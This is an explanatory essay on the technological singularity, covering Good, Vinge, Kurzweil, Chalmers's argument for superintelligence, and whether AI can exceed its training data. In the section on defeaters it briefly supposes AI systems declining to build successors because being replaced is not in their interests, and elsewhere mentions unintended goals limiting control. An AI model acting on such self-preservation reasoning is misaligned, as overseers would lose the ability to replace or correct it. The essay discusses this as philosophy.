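# The technological singularity: whether general AI would outgrow its training data and surpass human intelligence

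## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers have meant several different things by the word since the 1950s. The version that now gets the most argument is a claim about AI, and it has four steps:

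1. People build an AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, including the work of building AI.
2. That system, or a successor, stops being bounded by what people taught it.
3. It comes to surpass human intelligence, and by a lot.
4. Better AI is better at building AI, so the improvement feeds on itself.

A person can accept some of these four steps and reject others. Machines might surpass people and then improve only slowly, because each gain takes more work than the last. AI might also speed up AI research considerably without ever getting far beyond the human work it learned from. People often present evidence for one step as evidence for all four, which is a reason to consider each separately.

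Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs about as well as a capable human across nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains, so it would have to beat the best chemists at chemistry and the best lawyers at law. Recursive self-improvement means repeatedly using AI to build better AI. Humans may take part, and the improvement need not speed up. A team that uses one coding model to help write the next is already doing this in a modest way. An intelligence explosion is a much more extreme process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, until they far surpass human intelligence.

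### One word, three ideas

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. After John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not go on.

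That sentence is all Ulam reported of the conversation, which he didn't date. He used no quotation marks, so the wording is his paraphrase, though later writers sometimes print it as von Neumann's own. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann wondering whether people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, with no mention of thinking machines.

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces it to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. "Essential singularity" also has a narrower technical meaning: a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam and von Neumann both knew that meaning, but nobody can now tell whether either intended it. The word has been associated ever since with both growth toward infinity and behavior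 that nobody can describe precisely.

The mechanism behind the singularity claim came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, though he didn't use the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

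The argument is very short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". If the machine could design a better machine, then a better machine could exist, but it doesn't follow that the next one would be as large an improvement or arrive any sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing assumptions, and most of the serious dispute is about those.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. He gave a fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be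 surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described three routes besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

He expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Natural selection works through actual births and deaths, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals, and they could use that speed to create even more intelligent minds.

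Vinge called this a singularity because of its effect on forecasting. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had met the problem first. They were used to setting their wildest futures millions of years away, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now found they could not see past the near future. Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

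Being unable to follow a better mind's reasoning rules out only some predictions. A passenger who couldn't fly a plane can still predict that the pilot will land it. Vinge himself went on to make several predictions about life in the "Post-Human era".

The third idea is accelerating change, and its main advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that biological evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to make the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, such as doubling every year. Kurzweil also claimed "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001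 rate.

These three ideas don't fit together well. Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that designs machines, but Kurzweil's law doesn't, since he traces the acceleration back to the first cells. Vinge holds that people cannot see past the singularity, while Kurzweil thinks they have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life beyond it. Kurzweil also says that his curve contains no mathematical singularity. Its growth rates stay finite and there is no rupture, though the event would look like one to people with present-day minds. In a true mathematical singularity, the quantity would pass every finite level before some fixed date. A doubling time, however short, doesn't settle whether self-improving AI could follow a curve like that, because the answer depends on the equation that describes its growth.

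Even so, people have often treated these ideas as one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Good set a lower bar, which was to surpass any one man. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he also described it as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is Kurzweil's singularity, and a reader who took it for Good's would think Altman had announced something much bigger.

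### The case from computing power

Kurzweil's version is the one with numbers and a date. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued as the technology changed from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and another technology to take over, as had happened each time before.

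The date of 2045 comes from Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the sum behind it, which goes roughly like this:

- In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world by then spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of a thousand dollars.
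- So each year's new machines add at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ computations per second. That is also Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains put together.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶, and a year's new machines come to a billion times the capacity of the whole human race.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the last of these points. For human-level AI he gives 2029, by which time, in words that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. (In Good's explosion people get left behind. In Kurzweil's singularity they come along.)

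AI Impacts could find no good reason for choosing a billion. If adding the equivalent of all human brains every year in the early 2030s doesn't count as a profound disruption, it is hard to see what is special about a billion times that. The 2045 date looks more like a guess at a date by which something must surely have happened.

The main objection is that more computing power does not by itself produce more intelligence, since a faster computer just runs a bad program faster. Vinge had already made much the same point, suggesting that a dog's mind run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life would probably not arrive at any human insight. He called the merely faster kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds better in some other way, which he admitted was hard to describe. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware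 would become very powerful, but nobody would work out how to automate the complex design work needed to improve it further. Performance would then level off, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

Kurzweil accepted the premise of the objection. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He answered that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. But AI Impacts points out that this shows only that the software would improve fast in some sense, not that it would be ready when the hardware was.

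Kurzweil was more accurate about the importance of hardware than about how the software would be developed. The AI systems that people now argue about did need enormous computing power, but engineers built them by training networks on text that people had written, not from brain scans. That changed what proponents of the singularity have to explain.

### How a present-day model learns

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behavior depends on numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The program takes in text and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training then adjusts the weights automatically, in two main stages.

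In pretraining, the first stage, the training program hides the last word of something a person wrote, such as "the ship sailed into the harbor", and the model assigns a probability to every candidate. If the model gives "harbor" a probability of q, the program records an error of −log q, which is zero when q equals 1 and grows without limit as q falls toward zero. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text from websites, books and computer code. The model picks up grammar, facts and ways of getting from a question to an answer because they all help with prediction.

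All those examples are the model's training data. A newly pretrained model is good at continuing a document the way a person might have, but that alone does not make it useful, so developers usually train it further on sample answers written for the purpose.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model now writes whole answers, often many to the same question, and each receives a score. The score may be based on people's judgments of which answer is better, or it may come from a program that checks whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. A score that a program can reliably compute this way is called a verifiable reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

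In pretraining, the right answer is always what a person wrote, but in reinforcement learning it is whatever scores well, even if no person has ever written it.

In his 1965 passage, Good defined his machine as one that surpasses everyone, but he didn't explain how it would reach that point. Reaching it is most of the problem for present-day AI that starts out by predicting human text, because it's unclear why a machine that got its abilities by imitating people would surpass them.

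Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a brain-like machine that people would train much as they bring up a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. These two methods roughly correspond to the two stages above. Once the machine reached the level of "the baby Newton", people would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

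Good also saw that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful", with a huge memory and a modicum of intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Critics say much the same about language models today. Good called this possibility a "ceiling" and thought there probably wasn't one. But he gave little argument for this, and he didn't connect the ceiling with what the machine had learned from.

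The modern dispute starts with that connection. The arrival of AGI is mostly an assumption of the argument, and it is examined next, along with the other premises of Chalmers's version. The longest discussion is about whether AI would outgrow what people taught it. That depends on what independence from training data could mean, how a system can outperform its human examples, what limits learning once new human data stops coming, and whether AI has yet produced knowledge that people did not have. Surpassing human intelligence "by a lot" makes sense only if superhuman intelligence can be measured, so measurement is the next topic. The last topic is self-feeding improvement, including the mathematics of when it would speed up without limit, the diminishing returns and bottlenecks that could hold it back, and the measurements that AI companies have begun to publish of their own research.

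## The argument, premise by premise

Good got from one very clever machine to an intelligence explosion in a couple of sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, went through the same reasoning slowly enough for a critic to say where it goes wrong. He sorted machines into three grades. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

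1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. If they build AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ arrives, then AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

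The argument has the form P; if P then Q; if Q then R; therefore R. This form is valid, meaning that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are, so a skeptic has to reject at least one of the three premises. Writing the argument out was meant to make skeptics say which one, and it only partly worked. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. He counted about seven of the commentators as wholehearted skeptics, and only three of them engaged with the premises in detail.

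All of this assumes that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, a large assumption discussed separately later.

### Whether there will be AI

Chalmers supports the opening premise with an argument from brain emulation and an argument from evolution. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways, as those of every other organ seem to. Chalmers then claims that people will before long be able to emulate that machine, simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. An emulation that behaves like an intelligent person would be AI, so he concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

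The step about capacity is the most doubtful, but a deadline of centuries makes it easier to believe. When a commentator objected that the brain might be too complex, Chalmers allowed one century for simulating cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

The argument from evolution is simpler. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that intelligence might evolve only a handful of times in the universe. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live in a place where it did, and that would be true whether it was easy or nearly impossible. Chalmers thought that the separate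 evolution of intelligence in octopuses was some evidence that it is easy, but from then on he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

Today's AI developers are not emulating brains. That doesn't hurt the emulation argument, which is meant to show that human-level AI is possible and leaves open how people will first build it. (It matters a good deal for the next premise.)

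### Objections that machines can't get there

The best-known objection is about whether computers can understand, rather than whether AI could surpass human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle imagined carrying out by hand every step of a program that simulates a Chinese speaker. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying that he would not come to understand Chinese just by going through those steps. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies his target as "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. Searle contrasted this with "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought.

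Searle's thought experiment doesn't limit how good the room's answers can be, so Chalmers sets it aside by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence is a matter of behavior. If the person in the room passed out designs for better computers without understanding them, the designs would still work. An intelligence explosion doesn't require the machine to be conscious, though whether it is conscious matters a lot for how people should treat it.

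The other famous objections do concern performance. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought doesn't consist of following explicit rules about symbols, so a computer that works this way can't reproduce it. Chalmers replies that this doesn't rule out the many machines that work in other ways. Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be a "subsymbolic" mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. A present-day language model is roughly that type of system, since its behavior comes from billions of learned weights rather than rules of thought that someone wrote. The objection is therefore weaker against current AI than it was against the AI of 1972.

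J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no program can match a human mind. Suppose a program prints statements about whole numbers, and only true ones. Gödel showed how to construct, from the program's text, a statement that is true exactly when the program never prints it. If the program printed this statement, it would be printing a falsehood, which it never does. So the program doesn't print the statement, and the statement is true. A person who follows this reasoning can see that the statement is true, and so knows something the program can't produce. The same construction works for every such program.

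*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a philosophy essay that defends this line of thought, lists the assumptions the argument needs. The person must never endorse a false statement of the relevant type, or at least be entitled to trust that the program doesn't. The person must also be able to grasp why the program is reliable. And the opponent must be one fixed program, not one that keeps getting stronger. The usual reply is that humans make mistakes. Someone who can't be sure that the program is free of errors can say only "if it makes no errors, the statement is true", and a program can print that sentence too.

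Chalmers adds that Penrose's conclusion wouldn't rule out AI even if it were right. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still takes it to be a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes. In the 2012 symposium, Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a system of a higher computational class, so AI could never lead to AI++. But AI++ might not need a higher class. Chalmers answered that if human brains are ordinary computers in this sense, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class. Intelligence evidently varies a lot within that class, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of it.

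Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the fullest recent case against AGI in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025). They call AGI "for mathematical reasons impossible". Their argument concerns complex systems such as the weather or the stock market, which are chaotic, never settle into equilibrium, and change their own parts and statistics over time. They argue that no model can predict such a system well enough for a machine to rely on the predictions.

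Simon (2023), in a review of the first edition, finds two arguments built on the premise that complex systems cannot be modeled accurately. The first is that people get by in a world full of complex systems, but a computer would need accurate models of those systems to do so, so it could not get by as people do. The second is that the brain is itself a complex system, so no program can copy it.

Simon doubts that people cope as well as the coping argument assumes. Imperfect computer models are arguably the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes. If those models are good enough for people to cope, machines can use them too. Otherwise, people can't cope either. On emulation, he distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same general type. A model that fails to predict where a particular hurricane will make landfall can still produce storms that behave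 like hurricanes. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence, but it wouldn't have to copy any particular person's brain.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, challenges the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly say that no known or existing mathematics is sufficient, which does not rule out future mathematics. Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need perfect models. Human drivers are far from perfect, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than they do.

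In a passage of the book that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that for human language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". On this view, conversation depends on what each speaker intends at the moment, so past conversations would be a poor guide to new ones. This looks wrong for ordinary conversation, because language models trained on past text now hold long conversations about new things. The argument may apply better to work where the past is a poor guide.

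The remaining possibility is that the brain isn't wholly mechanical, because something nonphysical that no one can reproduce helps drive behavior. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for such a strong form of it, but he doesn't regard the matter as settled. None of these objections refutes the premise. The argument from Gödel's theorem would at most rule out ordinary computer programs, and it depends on people being free from error, which they don't seem to be. The argument from complex systems would refute the premise if it worked, but it doesn't show that an AGI needs perfect models of the world or a perfect copy of a brain.

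### From AI to AI+

Chalmers bases his case for the next premise on the idea of an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says that if there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it. People will soon be able to extend that method, and extending it will yield AI+. The last two claims follow from the definition of "extendible", so his case depends on whether the method that produces AI is extendible.

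Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to go beyond it. The standard method, having a child and bringing it up, is reliable but has this limit. Chalmers remarks that if we get better at having sex, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Better schooling does help, but only up to the limits of the child's brain.

Copying a brain has the same problem. A crude emulation will improve as engineers add detail, but once it behaves like the original, more detail only makes it a more exact copy of the same mind. Engineers might reach AI+ by running the copy faster, running thousands of copies together, or altering its structure. The improvement would then come from those changes, with emulation supplying only the starting point.

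This leaves a gap between the premises, because the best argument that AI is possible relies on a method that doesn't by itself lead to AI+. Chalmers replies that a method that isn't extendible would soon help people find one that is. This is plausible, since emulated brains would be very useful for experiments, but it is a guess about how research would go.

Chalmers counts machine learning among the extendible methods. He expects that soon after people use it to produce an AI, they will improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. This is reasonable for learning in general, but less obvious for a system that learns from human examples. Language models are pretrained to match human writing, and more computing power and better algorithms make the match closer. Past some point, this looks a lot like improvement in brain emulation, where extra effort produces a more faithful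 copy.

Dependence on training data bears on premise two of the singularity argument. If learning from people produces systems that approach human ability but never exceed it, premise two could fail even though premise one is true. The world would get AI, perhaps very cheap and very fast, but AI+ would require a different method.

A brain emulation copies one person, but a language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, who together know more than any one of them. After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't tie the reward to what people have written. Reinforcement learning could therefore be the extendible method that a non-extendible one leads to. Chalmers's argument can't settle whether it is, because a method only counts as extendible if improving it produces more intelligent systems. Whether a particular method does that has to be judged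 from what trained systems do.

McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean, roughly, that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and most computer scientists believe it is false. But a result like this could at most rule out methods that people can go on extending forever. Chalmers replied that he needs only "small finite extendibility", enough to get from AI to AI+, and that extendible methods play no part in premise three.

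"Small" somewhat understates the improvement required. Chalmers defines AI as matching an average person and AI+ as surpassing the most intelligent one, so the method has to extend from average human ability to beyond the highest before its result counts as AI+.

A skeptic could also say that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they sit on a local peak with no easy path to a higher one. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that evolution happened to stop so near the limit. He also thinks designers can escape local peaks because they can spot a promising design some distance away and jump to it, while evolution has to move in small steps.

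### From AI+ to AI++

The last premise is Good's reasoning with its missing assumption added. That assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that the designers of the first AI+ have an intelligence of 100 on some suitable scale, and that the best machine they can design has 110, which is 10% more. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine that this AI+ can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the designers could, so it has at least 121. The same reasoning gives at least 133.1 for the next machine, and at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ after n generations. If a hundred times the designers' intelligence counts as AI++, 49 generations are enough.

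Now suppose that the gains halve each time, so that 10% leads to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Chalmers mentions this pattern himself as the way his thesis might fail. The two cases start out the same and end up nowhere near each other:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
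| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, every machine is more intelligent than its designer and designs a better one, so recursive self-improvement never stops. But intelligence never rises past about 121.4. That is higher than the original designers' level, but the gap is far smaller than the one between a mouse and a human.

Faster generations wouldn't help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, when growth comes in steps like these, the level passes every finite value before a fixed date only if the gains add up to infinity and the times between generations add up to a finite total. Gains that keep halving fail the first condition because their sum is finite.

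Some cases fall in between. If the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each being 10% divided by the generation number, improvement has no ceiling. But reaching a hundred times the starting level would take more than 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation a second, that is over a hundred times the age of the universe. So the size of the gains over the next few dozen generations matters much more than whether improvement has a limit.

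Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He also concedes that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. The thesis can be true on one measure and false on another, such as the logarithm of the first, so the measure has to fit what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is good evidence that a small advantage in a designer can make a big difference to the design, but weaker evidence for a chain of such differences, because it covers a single step and Turing had centuries of other people's mathematics to work with.

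In the 2012 symposium, McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the increases can't shrink toward zero. He is right, but this definition doesn't show that such a next generation will exist, and only the proportionality thesis gives a reason to think it will. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue, and called it "a mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had focused on it. Philosophers have since taken it up. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the argument lack support, an objection related to the evidence on diminishing returns discussed later.

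The most useful test Chalmers reports came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, and it isn't clear that anyone can train a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and each pupil has an ordinary human brain, which limits what teaching can do. A defender of Good can reply that AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons, which is a real difference. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's version convincing. It also needs support from facts about how hard AI design gets as AI improves.

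Chalmers argues that even if intelligence levels off, machines could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and says that this would be very close to AI++. Such a being would change the world, but he stipulated in his 2010 paper that added speed alone does not count as added intelligence, so this outcome would differ from the one in the argument's conclusion.

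### What "absent defeaters" concedes

Chalmers describes several ways a singularity might fail to happen, but he counts only some of them as defeaters. He calls three others structural obstacles: an upper limit on intelligence, an inability of humans to build anything smarter than themselves, and diminishing returns. If one of these is real, a premise is false and the argument fails. He adds that explosive growth in one capacity, such as programming ability, might not improve the capacities people care about, such as scientific skill.

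Defeaters are reasons why systems that could create more intelligent systems don't do so. They do not contradict the premises. Some are situational, such as a world war, a technological accident, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may not want to build AI+, or governments may prevent it. AI+ systems might also decline to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they concluded that being replaced was not in their interests.

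So the conclusion is a claim about what intelligent systems will be able to do, not a forecast. Someone who expects every government to impose an effective ban on AI+ can accept the whole argument. Prinz (2012) suggested in the symposium that humanity might well destroy itself before any singularity, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers was happy to leave that open, since a catastrophe is a defeater and he had claimed only that a singularity would come if there were no defeaters.

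Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he isn't sure that they could hold indefinitely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a ban would only make it more likely that another country built it first. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ eager to build its successors would be enough to continue the process if it came first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to block it.

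Shortages are the hardest case to classify. Suppose that each new generation of AI needs ten times as much computing power as the last, and that eventually there aren't enough chips. One could say that the current system has the capacity to design a better one but circumstances prevent it, which makes the shortage a situational defeater and leaves the argument intact. One could also say that a system that can't get the chips never had that capacity, in which case the proportionality thesis fails. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry but says this doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters more for prediction, because superintelligence doesn't arrive on either reading.

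## What it would mean for an AI to be independent of its training data

Chalmers's argument left open whether a system that learns from human examples can go beyond them. People often put this by saying that AI will "escape its training data", a phrase that covers at least four different claims:

1. The system performs better than the people who produced the data.
2. It reaches truths that the data state nowhere.
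3. It goes on learning after its training ends.
4. It pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

Each of these can be true without the others. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers far more reliably than its designers do, and the answer may be a number that nobody has ever written down. It learns nothing from this and has no goals. (It has no training data either, so its designers' instructions have to play that part here.)

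A chess program could learn from the games of weak players and always make the move that most of them made in similar positions. If the players all make different mistakes, the most common move is usually sound, and the program can beat every one of them using only moves that they played. But if the players love capturing pieces, and the program comes to aim at captures even when this loses the game, it has a goal nobody intended and plays worse than the players it learned from.

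A theorem prover is a program that derives consequences from axioms by fixed rules. A simple one soon produces theorems that appear in no book, mostly because they are uninteresting, but any mathematician would be better at proving interesting ones. A physicist taught from textbooks keeps learning for decades after her last exam, but much of what she learns is already known to other physicists, and she may never surpass the people who wrote the textbooks.

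| Case | Outperforms its teachers | Reaches unstated truths | Keeps learning | Has an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that plays the most common move | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simple theorem prover | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary physicist | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program that aims at captures | No | No | No | Yes |

Physicists are another example of how learning from other people doesn't have to limit what someone can discover. Einstein learned physics from other people's books and lectures, and nobody thinks this limited his discoveries.

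To surpass human intelligence, a machine has to outperform the people it learned from in nearly every field, and to do original science it has to discover truths that nobody has stated. Learning after training would help, though a series of improved successors could surpass humans without it. Unintended goals affect whether people could control such a machine, but they don't make it more capable.

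### Whether anything can come out that nobody put in

An old objection to AI is that a computer can't produce more than people put into it. A theorem in information theory seems to prove this.

The theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a camera photographs a car's number plate, and the last digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. The photo is blurred and always leaves two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries about 2.3 bits of information about the digit. Software can sharpen the picture until it shows a crisp 8, but if the blur fits a 3 equally well, the 8 is a guess that will be wrong half the time.

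The data-processing inequality says that no software can do better. If a program computes Z from Y, and has no other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. Now let X be the world, Y the training data and Z the model's answers. The answers can't carry more information about the world than the data did. Nor does it help if the model writes training text for a successor, because that is only more processing of the same data.

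The theorem is correct but settles little, as the board game Go shows. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fit on a page, yet they determine the best play in every position, because the game has no chance or hidden information and, with a rule against endless repetition, has to end. Nobody knows what the best play is, because there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to work through.

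In the theorem's terms, anyone who knows the rules of Go has no uncertainty about best play, so a machine that discovered best play would add no information. People clearly mean something else when they ask whether a machine has discovered something new.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman without learning from human games. Because the game's rules and the learning method are both short, standard information theory implies that the program learned almost nothing, yet its trained weights contain megabytes of information. They attribute this discrepancy to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

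Even some strong skeptics about self-improving AI agree that the inequality can't decide the question. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give an example that amounts to looking for a prize in a row of n closed boxes. The row as a whole fixes where the prize is. But someone with time to open only b of the boxes learns, on average,

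log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

With 1,024 boxes, opening 100 gives about 1.1 bits, opening 512 gives 5.5, and opening them all gives the full 10. The contents of the boxes stay the same. More work makes more of the information available, but never more than 10 bits.

The information in data differs from the knowledge that an observer with limited computing power can extract from them. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of that knowledge, which they call epiplexity. They consider every program that can predict the data within a given time limit, and add each program's length to the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. The program with the smallest total is the best description of the data available to an observer with that much computing power. Its length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer.

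The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the patterns are repetitive, and the model soon learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress, as if the results were random. Under rule 54, it kept improving and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so a short rule can produce data with almost nothing to learn or with a great deal.

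In another test with rule 54, a model with enough computing power to work through the steps one at a time suddenly performed better, and its epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the model had probably found the simple rule itself. A Go player with unlimited computing power would likewise need only the rules. Openings, strong shapes and a feel for the position are worth learning because real players can't calculate everything.

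Epiplexity has limits as evidence about AI. It measures how much structure a model has picked up, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may not help with a particular task. Their estimates also level off for any fixed dataset as computing power grows, so adding computing power does not yield unlimited knowledge from limited data.

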